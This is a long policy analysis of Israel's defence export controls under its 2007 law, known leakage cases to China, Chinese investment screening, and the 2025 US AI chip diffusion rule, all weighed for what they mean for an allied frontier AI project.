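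The United States had wanted the understanding to cover Israeli sales to several countries, while Israel wanted it to cover only China and suspected that American companies were trying to keep out a competitor. Israeli officials pointed to India, where the United States was offering a version of its Patriot missile defence system but had blocked Israel from selling the Arrow, which Israel and the United States had developed together. American officials replied that the Arrow, unlike the Patriot, exceeded the range and payload limits of an international agreement on missile exports. An AI project that restricted what its members could sell while American companies sold similar products would provoke the same complaint.

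### What needs a licence under the 2007 law

The *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007), which Israel's Ministry of Defense has published in an unofficial English translation, took effect on 31 December 2007. Before that, the ministry licensed exports under a 1991 order. An exporter must now register with the ministry, then obtain a marketing licence before promoting a product or beginning negotiations and an export licence before delivering anything. The ministry may refuse an export licence even if it has granted a marketing licence.

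The marketing licence addresses one of the main problems in the Phalcon case, in which Israel had already signed a contract when the dispute became serious. Officials can now stop a deal before there is a customer to compensate. DECA, which issues the licences, interprets marketing broadly. Its enforcement booklet of November 2024 describes an exporter who sent a price quotation to a middleman not named in its licence and argued that it had not started the conversation. DECA replied that a quotation counts as marketing even when the customer asks for it.

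The law covers three kinds of export:

- Defence equipment, which means weapons and missile equipment, and dual-use equipment intended for military use.
- Defence know-how, which includes plans, formulas, engineering specifications and training, as well as information about how armed forces are organised and fight.
- Defence services, such as designing, repairing or upgrading equipment, or teaching someone to use it.

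The list of services specifically includes upgrades. An Israeli company that wanted to repeat the Harpy work would need a licence whether it called the work a repair or an upgrade. However, DECA has exempted the return of equipment that comes to Israel for servicing if the company sends it back within ten years of the original export. Its booklet mentions an exporter who broke this rule by returning a product after about 13 years. The Harpies were around ten years old in 2004, so it is unclear whether the exemption would have covered a genuine repair.

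The law requires a licence to transfer know-how "through any means, including orally". This covers any transfer from Israel to a foreign country, and a conversation inside Israel if the listener is neither an Israeli citizen nor a resident. For dual-use technology, the law normally exempts basic scientific research and information that is legally available to the public.

### Who decides

The 2007 law left licensing in the defence ministry but gave the foreign ministry more influence. Two foreign ministry officials sit on each of the committees that advise DECA on marketing and some other licences, alongside representatives of the army and the intelligence services. If the foreign ministry objects, the dispute can go up through the heads of both ministries to a group of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister. For export licences, DECA only has to consult the foreign ministry.

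This improves on the system that produced the Phalcon dispute, because an official responsible for relations with Washington now sees a sale early. But the final decision can still be political, which was also the weakness in the Pegasus case. The law also gives the United States no part in the process. Officials may consider foreign relations and international obligations when they refuse a licence, but the law does not require them to follow American advice.

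DECA licenses dual-use goods for armed forces, police and intelligence services, while the economy ministry licenses controlled dual-use goods for civilian customers under a separate order. An Israeli company would apply to DECA to sell a thermal camera to a foreign army, and to the economy ministry to sell the same camera to a hospital. Under the 2007 law, the economy ministry, then called the Ministry of Industry, Trade and Labor, has one seat on the committee for dual-use equipment.

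That arrangement works best when a customer's identity shows how it will use the goods. A Chinese cloud company is a civilian customer, but it can rent computing power to the Chinese army. For AI, the economy ministry would therefore have to judge military use, which DECA is better equipped to do.

### Brokers and penalties

A broker who arranges an export from Israel needs a marketing licence, even if the broker is unpaid and only introduces the parties. The law also requires a licence from Israelis who arrange a transfer of weapons between two foreign countries, but this requirement takes effect only after the defence minister publishes a notice. According to DECA's booklet, it still did not apply in November 2024, almost 17 years after the law came into force. An Israeli could therefore arrange a sale of weapons from, say, Eastern Europe to China without this licence, provided that the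 deal did not violate a UN Security Council resolution. The rules on military goods in transit through Israel and on exporters' annual reports were not in force either.

Exporting or marketing without a licence carries up to three years in prison or a fine, which was 6.78 million shekels (nearly $2 million) in 2024. The maximum rises to five years or 11.3 million shekels in severe circumstances, such as when the goods are classified or go to an enemy state, or when the exporter breaks a licence condition that excludes particular countries. China is not an enemy state under Israeli law, so an unlicensed sale of unclassified equipment to a Chinese customer would normally be the lesser offence.

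DECA can also impose a civil fine of about one million shekels, or half that for a first offence, without going to court. The fine would be a serious expense for a small workshop but trivial for a company with a contract worth hundreds of millions. Losing its registration would hurt such a company much more, because it could no longer get licences to export arms.

### Whether the law would cover an AI model

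The law predates frontier AI, and how far it applies to a model depends mostly on what the model is for. If an Israeli company trained a model to steer attack drones, the weights and source code would very probably count as information needed to produce or use defence equipment. The company would then need an export licence to email them to a foreign customer or to explain the training method over the telephone.

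A general-purpose model is harder to fit into the law. It begins as a civilian product, so the government would have to treat it as dual-use equipment, which the law defines as "materials and equipment". The law's definition of missile equipment includes software, but its dual-use definition does not, so a defendant could argue that a model's weights, being a file of numbers, are neither materials nor equipment. The dual-use category also relies on the Wassenaar list, which had no entry for model weights when the United States introduced its own control on them in January 2025. With a parliamentary committee's approval, the defence minister could remove much of the doubt by issuing an order that adds the weights of advanced models to the controlled goods.

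The same order could cover the know-how behind those models. Otherwise, an engineer who knows how to train a large language model could explain the method to a Chinese company without a DECA licence, unless the work was for a military customer. Companies might forbid this in employment contracts, but a breach of contract is not a crime and the government might not find out about it.

The law also applies to Israelis working abroad when their know-how is covered. DECA warns in its booklet that an Israeli resident who develops controlled cyber systems outside the country, even as an employee of a foreign company, needs a licence before starting the work or negotiating the contract. The booklet includes a notice on the same subject for people who are retiring or leaving military service. This is one of the law's most useful features for an AI project, because engineers changing jobs are one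 of the most likely ways for training methods to leak. However, it is hard to enforce, since DECA has no easy way to find out what Israeli programmers do abroad.

The law also has a gap for foreign companies inside Israel, because it treats any company incorporated there as Israeli, whoever owns it. On a plain reading, an Israeli engineer can pass controlled know-how to Israeli staff at a Chinese company's local subsidiary without an export licence. The subsidiary would need a licence to send the information to China, but the only people who knew about the transfer would work for the Chinese owner.

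A joint AI project could ask Israel to close these gaps before admitting it. This would not require a new law, but the minister would need to add model weights and training methods to the controlled goods and bring the brokering rules into force. Israel's willingness to do this would show its intentions better than a general promise to protect the project's technology.

### The Ricor coolers

The first important failure under the new law involved Ricor, an Israeli company that makes miniature coolers for infrared sensors. These sensors detect heat, so their own warmth can hide a faint target unless a cooler chills them to about minus 200 degrees Celsius. They have military uses in missiles and night-vision equipment, and civilian uses in science and industry.

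In 2013, coolers that Israel had licensed for export to France turned up in China. That December, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported that an American investigation had uncovered the transfer and that the head of DECA, Meir Shalit, had resigned over it. The case differs from the Phalcon and the Harpy because nothing on the public record indicates that Israel's government wanted the coolers to reach China. DECA had approved a sale to a close American ally, and its safeguards then failed to prevent the transfer to China.

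Under the 2007 law, if an export licence names the final user, the exporter may not let that customer pass the goods on without a second licence. DECA can also require a declaration from the customer and a certificate from the customer's government. But the duty falls on the Israeli exporter, who usually cannot monitor a French company's warehouse, and Israeli officials have no authority to search it.

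Shalit's resignation suggests that the Israeli government took the matter seriously, since senior officials rarely lose their jobs over a single shipment. But the Americans caught the transfer, and Israel's own controls did not. The case also involved a country that might well belong to an allied AI project. If a chip went from an American factory to an Israeli company, then to a French one and then to China, all three allies could have issued valid licences and still lost it. Belfield's proposed chip register would at least show which company had it last.

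### The loitering munitions built for China

The most serious known case since 2007 involved a private group of Israelis. On 11 February 2021 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, announced that it had investigated 20 people on suspicion of developing, testing and selling armed missiles to an Asian country that it did not name. AFP's *Israelis suspected of selling missiles to 'Asian country'* (2021) reports that some of them had worked in the defence industry. According to the police statement in The War Zone's *A Group Of Israelis Secretly Built And Tested Suicide Drones*, the suspects had received secret instructions and considerable sums of money from people connected to that country. Officials called the weapons cruise missiles, but they were loitering munitions like the Harpy, which are drones that circle before diving onto a target.

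In December 2021 prosecutors named China as the destination. They told ten people and three companies that they intended to charge them with security and weapons offences, money laundering and violations of the 2007 law. According to the prosecutors, Ephraim Menashe, the owner of the drone company Solar Sky, arranged the deal with Chinese companies competing for a contract to supply missiles to the Chinese army. He then hired the owners of another drone company, Innocon, and other specialists. The group allegedly built dozens of missiles, tested them inside Israel at some risk to people nearby, and secretly shipped them to China for millions of dollars. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Chinese army did not use the weapons.

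In 2006, police had investigated EMIT Aviation, a company Menashe founded, on similar suspicions. Globes' *EMIT Aviation owner suspected of selling UAVs to China* reports that police arrested the company's owners and employees on suspicion of selling surveillance drones and defence know-how to Chinese customers without permits. The Jerusalem Post's *Man questioned for illegal UAV sales* adds that police suspected forged documents and a false claim that the company had only lent a drone for display. The Times of Israel reported that the weapons in the later case used a more advanced version of the same technology. If the allegations in both cases are true, the earlier investigation and the new law did not deter someone the authorities already knew.

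It is uncertain whether a court ever heard the later case. Israel Hayom's *Israeli defense firms suspected of illegally exporting missiles to China* (2021) makes clear that prosecutors had only given notice of possible charges, although some reports in December 2021 said the suspects "were indicted". Israeli suspects have a right to a hearing before prosecutors file such charges, and Breaking Defense expected the hearing in February 2022. The suspects' lawyers were confident that prosecutors would then drop the case, and one suspect said the facts were "totally different" from the investigators' description. No outcome appears to have become public since, so the allegations remain unproven.

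Even so, the case provides some evidence about Israeli controls. The Shin Bet and the police investigated it and made it public, whereas Washington had to press Israel over the Harpy. They announced it despite Israel's interest in good relations with both China and the United States. But according to the prosecutors, the group had already built, tested and delivered dozens of weapons.

### Enforcement since 2021

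The Chinese companies seeking Israeli technology have also become harder to identify. According to Breaking Defense, the Biden administration warned Israel in late 2021 that China was running a network of companies in Israel to acquire defence technology. These companies looked legitimate and hid the real customer, sometimes behind a partnership with an Israeli firm. Israel's defence ministry ordered arms companies to report any such approach to its security department and the Shin Bet. An industry source said large companies have their own security departments, but small ones lack the means to recognise a suspicious request. Most Israeli AI companies are small, and many have never dealt with the defence ministry.

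DECA carries out about 100 inspections a year on average, and The Times of Israel put the number of licensed exporters at some 1,600 in 2021. At that rate, DECA would inspect each exporter about once every 16 years, although it can target the riskier ones and makes some surprise visits. It opened 95 enforcement cases in 2023 and 68 in the first ten months of 2024.

Many of the violations in its booklet are careless mistakes, such as trying to export under a licence that had expired four days earlier. In a much more serious case, an exporter repeatedly sent tank parts to a foreign company in a "sensitive country" and declared to customs that the parts needed no licence. The booklet names neither the exporter nor the country, so an allied government could not use it to judge whether the parts had gone to China.

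A June 2026 case shows that Israel also prosecutes companies over software. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli tech firm indicted over defense export violations* reports that prosecutors, under a plea agreement, charged Ability Computer and Software Industries and two company officials with aggravated smuggling and unlicensed defence marketing. They also charged the company with money laundering. The charges involved about 35 million shekels. The goods were defence software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Major Security Export Case*.

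Prosecutors have not said publicly where the software went or linked the case to China, and a court has banned publication of most other details. The secrecy may protect intelligence sources or a customer's identity, but other governments can learn how Israel handled the case only if Israel tells them privately. An AI project's membership agreement would need to give the other members a right to such information, because the details of a theft would show them which of their own secrets were at risk.

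## Chinese investment in Israel and American pressure to screen it

Israel stopped licensing weapons sales to China after the Harpy dispute, but in the 2010s Chinese companies bought stakes in hundreds of Israeli start-ups and won contracts for ports, tunnels and railways. The United States then pressed Israel to screen foreign purchases and contracts for risks to national security. Israel set up a committee for this in 2019 and strengthened it in 2022, but most purchases of technology companies are still outside its remit.

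### How money replaced weapons

Military relations between Israel and China recovered only slightly after the Phalcon and Harpy disputes. In *Sino-Israeli Security Relations*, Segev (2018) describes visits by generals and intelligence chiefs from 2010 on, but found no public evidence that Israel had changed its policy on arms exports. Business shifted to civilian projects instead. In 2016 IAI, which had made the Phalcon radar and the Harpy drones, announced a joint venture in China to maintain and repair aircraft.

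An investor can learn a lot without buying a controlled product. A shareholder with a seat on a start-up's board sees its product plans and meets its engineers. A company that buys the start-up can put those engineers to work on its own problems. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, did this in 2016 when it bought Toga Networks, an Israeli developer of software and chips, for $150 million. According to The Wire China, a business news site, Toga described itself on its website as "essentially Huawei's Israeli R&D center". Fortune (2017) reported that Huawei also bid for HexaTier, an Israeli cybersecurity company. The 2007 export law still restricts what such companies may send abroad, but many civilian products need no licence from DECA.

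The main worry about Chinese involvement in Israeli ports and railways is intelligence gathering. *Chinese Investment in Israeli Technology and Infrastructure*, a 2020 RAND study for the Pentagon, distinguishes between owning a company, which may give China sensitive technology or data, and operating infrastructure, which offers chances for surveillance and possibly some economic and political influence. The study named 11 Chinese companies that should concern Israel or the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel caught in the middle of growing US-China tensions*. It concluded that Washington should worry most about investments in technology that could give China a military or economic advantage.

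### How much Chinese companies invested

RAND's *The Evolving Israel-China Relationship* (2019) attributes China's interest to Israel's advanced technology and strategic location. RAND's 2020 study estimated that Chinese investors put $5.7 billion into at least 54 Israeli technology companies between 2011 and 2018. That total probably includes the $4.4 billion that a Chinese consortium paid in 2016 for Playtika, which makes casino games for mobile phones. If so, about three quarters of the money went to a company with little military value.

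Ella (2021), in *Chinese Investments in Israel*, built a larger database for INSS, covering 463 deals from 2002 to 2020 with a reported value of $19.4 billion. All but 14 were in technology, but those 14 were worth $10.3 billion, more than the reported value of all the technology deals. The 14 include eight infrastructure deals, all by Chinese state-owned companies, and two university deals, with the Technion and Tel Aviv University, worth about $430 million. Private companies and venture capital funds made most of the technology investments.

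The technology total is certainly too low, because Ella could find a price for only 131 of the 449 deals. The gaps are largest in some of the most sensitive fields. Ella counted 39 deals in chips and semiconductors, but the parties disclosed the price of fewer than one in five. Some Chinese money also reaches Israel through the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, so official statistics may record it under another country.

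Fadlon and Ben Tzur (2026), in *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel*, give the latest figures. The amounts in the table come from Israel's finance ministry, and the number of deals comes from IVC, an Israeli research company that tracks the technology industry.

| Year | Chinese investment | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 76 |
| 2019 | – | 40 |
| 2020 | $1.63 billion | 59 |
| 2021 | $470 million | 47 |
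| 2022 | $343 million | 42 |
| 2023 | $39 million | 13 |
| 2024 | about $800 million | 19 |
| 2025 | – | 5 (incomplete) |

The recovery in 2024 is mostly due to one purchase that was counted as Chinese investment. Playtika, an Israeli games company still under Chinese ownership, bought another games company, SuperPlay, for about $700 million. Without that purchase, Chinese investment would have been roughly $100 million, less than half a percent of all foreign investment in Israel that year.

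The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington policy group, reported informal assessments inside the US government that China controlled or influenced as much as a quarter of Israel's high-tech industry. IVC's data do not support this. According to Israel National News, Chinese investors took part in 12% of Israeli funding rounds in 2018, the peak year. Most rounds have several investors who each buy a small share, so the estimate could be right only if a small share counts as influence.

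The best data on AI companies come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. Its *Summary of Financing “The New Oil”* finds that American investors supplied 61% of the disclosed capital in private Israeli AI companies, while Chinese investors had an extremely limited role. Chinese investments had been declining since 2019 and tended to go to companies that also had many other foreign investors. But of the ten Israeli companies that CSET found had attracted the largest Chinese investments, six worked on autonomous vehicles, synthetic vision, robotics or edge computing (running software on a device instead of in a data centre), all of which have obvious military uses.

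Airobotics shows how a civilian investment can become a military concern. The company made autonomous drones for industry when the Chinese arm of the venture capital firm BlueRun invested in it in 2017, in a deal worth $32.5 million. It later began selling to the defence industry as well. A review only at the time of the investment would have missed this change unless the reviewers had predicted it.

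### The port terminal in Haifa

In 2015 Israel contracted Shanghai International Port Group (SIPG), a Chinese state-owned company, to operate a new terminal in Haifa for 25 years from 2021. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that SIPG was the only bidder. At the time, Israel had no procedure for weighing national security when choosing a foreign contractor, and Washington did not publicly object.

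INSS's *Foreign Involvement in Strategic Infrastructures Requires Clear Guidelines* dates the objections to three years later, in 2018, when former senior security and naval officials from both countries warned that Chinese control of the terminal was dangerous. The US Sixth Fleet visits Haifa at least once a year. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the RAND study, Chinese operatives at the port could try to identify a visiting warship's radars, electronic warfare equipment and the signals it emits. JINSA's *Curtailing Chinese Investment in Israel* argued that the terminal could keep US Navy ships from docking in Israel at all. The Navy does not appear to have published a formal objection.

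Haifa is built on a mountainside above the harbour, so a Chinese agent could photograph warships from a rented flat. The terminal would give China a permanent site at the water's edge, where cranes, cameras and radio equipment would not look suspicious. The operator would also handle cargo records, which could show when servers arrive and who receives them. If China were spying on an AI project, those records might be more useful than photographs of warships.

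In 2019 President Trump asked Netanyahu to limit Israel's ties with China. He and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that the United States might otherwise reduce security cooperation and intelligence sharing. Like the Harpy sanctions, this threat did not depend on military aid, but it did not get Israel to cancel the Haifa port contract. INSS judged in 2020 that cancelling would have high economic and political costs. Israel had already compensated China once, for cancelling the Phalcon sale.

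The terminal opened in September 2021, according to Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom. SIPG's contract runs until 2046, and there is no public sign that Israel has tried to change it. As with the Phalcon, Washington's public campaign began only after Israel had signed. Even FDD, which supports a tough policy on China, concedes in *Wary of China, Israel Toughens Screening of Foreign Investments* (2022) that the United States had signalled for years that business with China was acceptable, and that Washington shares responsibility for what followed.

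### The Sorek 2 desalination plant

The United States objected before Israel had awarded the contract for Sorek 2, planned as the world's largest desalination plant. In May 2020 the two finalists were the Israeli company IDE Technologies and Hutchison Water International, whose parent company is in Hong Kong. INSS lists the nearby Palmahim airbase among the sites where a Chinese presence worried Washington, because American forces use the base.

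The risk was harder to judge when the owner was from Hong Kong. Experts whom FDD (2020) consulted largely agreed that contracts with Hong Kong companies might be safer than those with mainland Chinese companies, but they expected the difference to shrink as Beijing tightened its control over the city.

A week before Pompeo visited Israel, David Friedman, then the US ambassador, warned in The Jerusalem Post that countries which exchange secrets as closely as Israel and the United States had to be careful about exposing them to a foreign power. Friedman now chairs the spyware company NSO. The day before Pompeo arrived on 13 May, Israel's Channel 13 reported that Netanyahu had told the new investment committee to reassess the tender because of American pressure. Pompeo spoke publicly about Chinese investment during the visit. On 24 May the finance ministry announced that IDE had won the tender.

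The ministry said IDE won on price, while the Israeli press saw the decision as a concession to Pompeo. Both could be true, because IDE may have made the cheaper offer and Netanyahu may also have wanted Hutchison to lose. If IDE was cheaper, the case is weak evidence of how Israel would treat a Chinese bid that was clearly better. INSS concluded that the outcome had only postponed a crisis with Washington.

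Chinese companies have won fewer Israeli infrastructure tenders since then, and Freedom House says Israel has kept them out of its 5G mobile networks. Chinese companies can still get construction work. Fadlon and Ben Tzur report that in 2025 they signed contracts worth about 7 billion shekels (roughly $2 billion) to build power plants for the Israeli company Dalia Energy. Under such contracts, the Chinese companies design and build the plants but do not own them.

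### What the 2019 committee could review

Israel had discussed a screening system for about three years before it created one. In July 2018, Omer Barlev, a member of parliament, proposed a bill for a formal process (Chaziza, 2019, *Screening Chinese Investment in Israeli Strategic Assets*). On 30 October 2019, the security cabinet chose an advisory committee instead. US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had visited Israel that week (Scheer, 2019, *With eye to China, Israel forms panel to vet foreign investments*).

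The Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2019), the cabinet's resolution, put the finance ministry's chief economist in charge of a committee with members from the National Security Council and the defence ministry. According to Axios' *Israel forms committee to monitor Chinese investments amid Trump pressure* (2019), the foreign ministry had argued for accepting the American demands but became only an observer.

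The committee could consider only investments that already needed approval from the central bank, the authorities for securities, insurance and savings, or the ministries of finance, transport, communications and energy. The sale of a software or chip company does not normally need approval from any of these regulators, so almost all technology start-ups were outside the committee's remit.

Where the committee did have a role, it worked as follows:

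- A regulator who was worried about a foreign investment could ask for the committee's opinion but did not have to. The committee could suggest that a regulator consult it, and the regulator could decline.
- The committee had 30 days to answer, and its members had to agree unanimously. If they disagreed or missed the deadline, the regulator was to assume that they saw no reason to stop the investment.
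- The regulator made the final decision and could ignore the committee's opinion. A regulator without legal authority to consider national security did not gain it from the resolution.

Under the text of the resolution, a single member could prevent the committee from objecting to a deal with China, and the committee's silence then counted as consent. If the defence ministry thought a Chinese purchase was dangerous and the finance ministry did not, the regulator would receive no warning from the committee. Axios reported nearly the opposite, that each member could veto a deal.

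The government deliberately left high-tech out of its investment screening. Ella (2019), in *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel*, writes that the finance ministry and other economic bodies feared strict oversight would scare investors away and might even drive skilled people abroad. This fear was reasonable, since Israeli high-tech depends on foreign money. But Ella also lists AI, cybersecurity and robotics as civilian fields with growing military uses. He expected the omission to cause further friction with Washington, which had asked for stronger limits on technology investments in particular.

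### The changes of 2022

Israel replaced the resolution on 12 October 2022, under Prime Minister Yair Lapid. The Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2022) made the foreign ministry a full member of the committee and gave the committee 45 days to respond, with a possible extension of 15 days. The committee could ask other government bodies for information.

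The old resolution applied mainly to investors under foreign control. The new one also covers groups in which foreigners hold at least 20%, or as little as 5% if the committee fears serious harm. A Chinese company can therefore no longer avoid review by taking a minority share in an Israeli-led consortium.

Referral to the committee is mandatory only for some public tenders, although FDD reported that it had become mandatory for sensitive deals. If a regulator has listed a field as sensitive, officials running a tender in that field must consult the committee, normally while they are still screening bidders. Under this rule, a contract like Haifa's would have gone to the committee before Israel signed it, provided the transport ministry had listed ports as sensitive. In other cases, the regulator still decides whether to refer a deal.

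The reform did not change the list of regulators, so it did nothing about technology companies. The committee still needs unanimity, and regulators can still overrule it. The cabinet also gave the finance minister 180 days to publish a draft law that would let regulators weigh national security when they approve investments. No such law appears to have passed. In *GPG Corporate M&A 2025 Vol 1*, a guide for lawyers, Platt, Shapira and Pasker (2025) still describe the advisory committee as Israel's national security review.

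### How the American committee differs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, includes officials from several departments. It can review a foreign takeover of an American business in any industry. In 2018 Congress extended its powers to some minority investments, including those that give a foreign investor a board seat or access to technical information at a company with critical technology. Some investors must notify CFIUS before they complete a deal. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell.

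In the largest case, in 2018, CFIUS delayed an attempt by the chip company Broadcom, then based in Singapore, to buy its American rival Qualcomm. Officials feared that the takeover would help Huawei in the race to build 5G networks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Trump then blocked the $142 billion deal, although neither company was Chinese.

Israel's committee has no comparable powers. Mondaq, a legal news site, noted in 2019 that the committee could not cancel deals or enforce its opinions, and that the cabinet had created no new duty to report investments. The 2022 reform did not let the committee cancel deals. Committees in Australia, Canada and Germany also operate under laws on foreign investment, whereas Israel's rests on a cabinet decision that another cabinet could reverse.

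Suppose a Chinese venture fund offers $20 million for 15% of a start-up that makes chips for running AI models, and asks for a board seat. If the start-up is American, it may have to notify CFIUS, which could allow the investment on condition that the fund gives up the seat and sees no designs. If the start-up is Israeli, none of the listed regulators has to approve the sale, so the Israeli committee would not review it. DECA would have authority only if the company planned to export something that the 2007 law controls.

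### What Washington has asked for since 2025

No new screening law or specific American demand for one has become public since the start of 2025. Washington has instead treated investment as part of broader cooperation on technology. In 2022 President Biden and Prime Minister Lapid began a strategic dialogue on advanced technologies, with a working group on what they called trusted technology ecosystems. Their statement did not name China. According to Fadlon and Ben Tzur, the current Trump administration has continued this general approach, and Israel has also signed a strategic cooperation agreement on AI with the United States.

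The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is the nearest thing to a new commitment on investment screening. Its ten signatories, including Israel, the United States, Britain, Japan, India and the UAE, intend to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). According to NEWSru.co.il, joint working groups will address how to protect AI hardware and software, data centres, energy systems and communications. Its account does not mention investment screening, but the working groups could take it up, since a purchase can transfer technology as effectively as theft.

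### Whether the risk was overstated

Fadlon and Ben Tzur think Israeli security officials and journalists have exaggerated the threat. China supplied about 3% of foreign investment in Israel in 2024, while the United States supplied about two thirds. Over the past three years, China's economic involvement has been similar to that of Sweden, France or India. Chinese state-owned investors have almost disappeared, and much of the remaining Chinese investment goes to medical technology and financial software.

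Trade in goods between Israel and China, by contrast, reached a record $21.7 billion in 2025, mostly because Israel imported more, while its exports to China were at their lowest since 2015. Ben Tzur (2025) observes in *Biased Neutrality* that China has criticised Israel throughout the war that began in 2023 but has kept and even strengthened economic ties. Much of Israel's earlier technology exports to China came from an American company, Intel. Ella found that electronic components made up 51% of Israeli exports to China between 2015 and 2018, and that Intel accounted for more than 80% of those components. Intel was therefore responsible for at least 40% of all Israeli exports to China in that period, mainly by sending chips from its Israeli factories to China for testing and assembly.

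The screening committee's contribution to the fall in investment is harder to judge. Deals dropped from 76 in 2018 to 40 in 2019, before the committee began work in January 2020. The committee also has no authority over most technology deals, so it could have discouraged them only by signalling that Chinese investors were less welcome. China had restricted some outbound investments since late 2016 and tightened its control of technology companies in 2021. The pandemic, American pressure and the war probably did more than the committee. If these conditions change, Chinese investors could return to Israeli AI companies without facing any new legal obstacle.

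The investment figures are also a poor guide to how much technology China obtains. A fund can learn about a promising design by investing a few million dollars, which hardly affects the national total. INSS pointed out in 2020 that the committee did not consider investments that gave the investor less than control or went through venture capital funds. This gap has become more important because most Chinese investors since 2023 have been private investors and venture funds. The committee can examine a state-owned company that wants to run a port, but few such companies now invest in Israel.

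A minority shareholder seldom has a right to source code or model weights, and an American investor in the same company has good reason to object if a Chinese one asks for them. No public case shows that a Chinese shareholder took military AI technology out of Israel. But no Israeli agency is responsible for looking for such transfers, so if one did happen, Israel would probably learn of it by luck or from American intelligence, as with the Ricor coolers.

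An allied AI project could close much of this gap by contract. It could require every Israeli supplier to disclose its shareholders, including the investors behind any venture fund, and to report changes before they take effect. It could also refuse to work with companies that give Chinese investors board seats or technical information. Israel's economic ministries had a strong argument against such rules in 2018, when Chinese investors took part in one funding round in eight. They took part in only five known deals in 2025, so the rules would now cost Israel very little. But a contract would not cover an engineer who left the project to found a start-up with Chinese money. Israel would need a law giving its committee authority over technology companies to cover that case.

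## The 2025 US chip rule that put Israel in the second tier

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed 18 countries whose companies could buy unlimited numbers of advanced AI chips. Israel was not on the list. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, but it remains the most explicit American statement of which allies could be trusted to train and hold frontier models.

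### The three tiers

BIS announced the rule on 13 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to its Federal Register notice, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. About 150 countries, including Israel, were in the second tier. Their companies needed a licence for large orders, and each country had a quota. The third tier, which included China and Russia, faced an almost complete ban.

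In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and "closely allied countries". All eight countries that Forethought would make co-founders of a joint project with the United States are among the 18 in the first tier. The second tier included Israel, Poland, Romania, Hungary, Mexico, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

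Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* called the decision a severe blow and pointed out that some of the companies selling the restricted processors develop them in Israel. A separate exception in the rule protected that work by letting private companies receive chips and design technology for developing and making more chips anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia's Israeli engineers could have continued designing chips under this exception, but it did not cover chips bought to train AI models.

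### The quota in numbers

BIS set the quotas in units of computing power, so a faster chip used up more of a country's allowance. The unit, total processing performance, is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when the rule came out, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000.

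The regulation (BIS, 2025) allowed each second-tier country 790 million units. Dividing that by the H100's score gives the 50,000 "advanced GPUs" in the White House's official summary, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The other limits convert in the same way.

| Limit or purchase | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 750 |
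| National quota, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| National quota after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One approved national data-centre operator, by 2027 | 320,000 | 141,000 |
| Israel's national supercomputer | 9,100 | 4,000 |

The quota was a single total for the three years. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* described it as 50,000 chips a year, which would have made it three times as large. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its quota and refused them after that.

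The 4,000 B200s in Israel's national supercomputer would have used about 18% of the country's quota, so the cap would not have stopped the order. It would still have needed a licence, because it was more than five times what one buyer could import in a year without one. Nebius, the Amsterdam-based company that operates the machine, could also have applied for the "universal" status open to data-centre companies from first-tier countries. A company with that status could build in Israel without using Israel's quota, provided it kept no more than 7% of its AI computing power there. To keep 4,000 B200s in Israel, Nebius would have needed the equivalent of about 57,000 worldwide.

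Small orders did not count towards the quota either. If thirty Israeli universities and companies had each bought the most they could without a licence, they would have imported as much computing power in one year as the quota allowed in three. For most Israeli buyers, the rule would mainly have meant paperwork.

The cap could have constrained a large commercial data centre or an attempt to train a frontier model. If Israel had used its whole quota for B200s and run them for a year, it would have had about 190 million chip-hours, worth about $670 million at the Israel Innovation Authority's price of $3.50 an hour. One frontier training run in 2026 costs roughly that much, so it would have left nothing for anyone else who needed a licence.

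An Israeli company could have avoided the national quota by becoming an approved "national" operator, with its own much larger allowance. This required an arrangement between the US and Israeli governments. The operator had to report Chinese shareholdings, except for very small stakes in some listed companies. It also had to show that it could verify that its chips had not left the country, and make sure that nobody used them for unlawful surveillance. BIS could have withdrawn the status from a company that did not comply. The shareholder reporting resembles what an allied project would want from Israeli suppliers.

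### The limits on frontier models

The rule would have affected a joint AI project more through its limits on model weights than through its chip quotas. The limits on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless a published model was at least as capable. BIS would normally have refused a licence to send such weights to any organisation headquartered outside the first tier.

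An American company could have stored its model weights in its own data centre in Israel if it met the security requirements, but it would have needed a licence to give them to an Israeli company or ministry. Approved operators would also have needed BIS's permission to train such a model in Israel. They could have adapted an existing one there if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training.

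These limits also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. An Israeli lab that trained a frontier model in Tel Aviv would have needed American permission to share its own weights with another Israeli company. Under the older rules that governed the Phalcon and the Harpy, Washington had no such legal power over products Israel developed itself.

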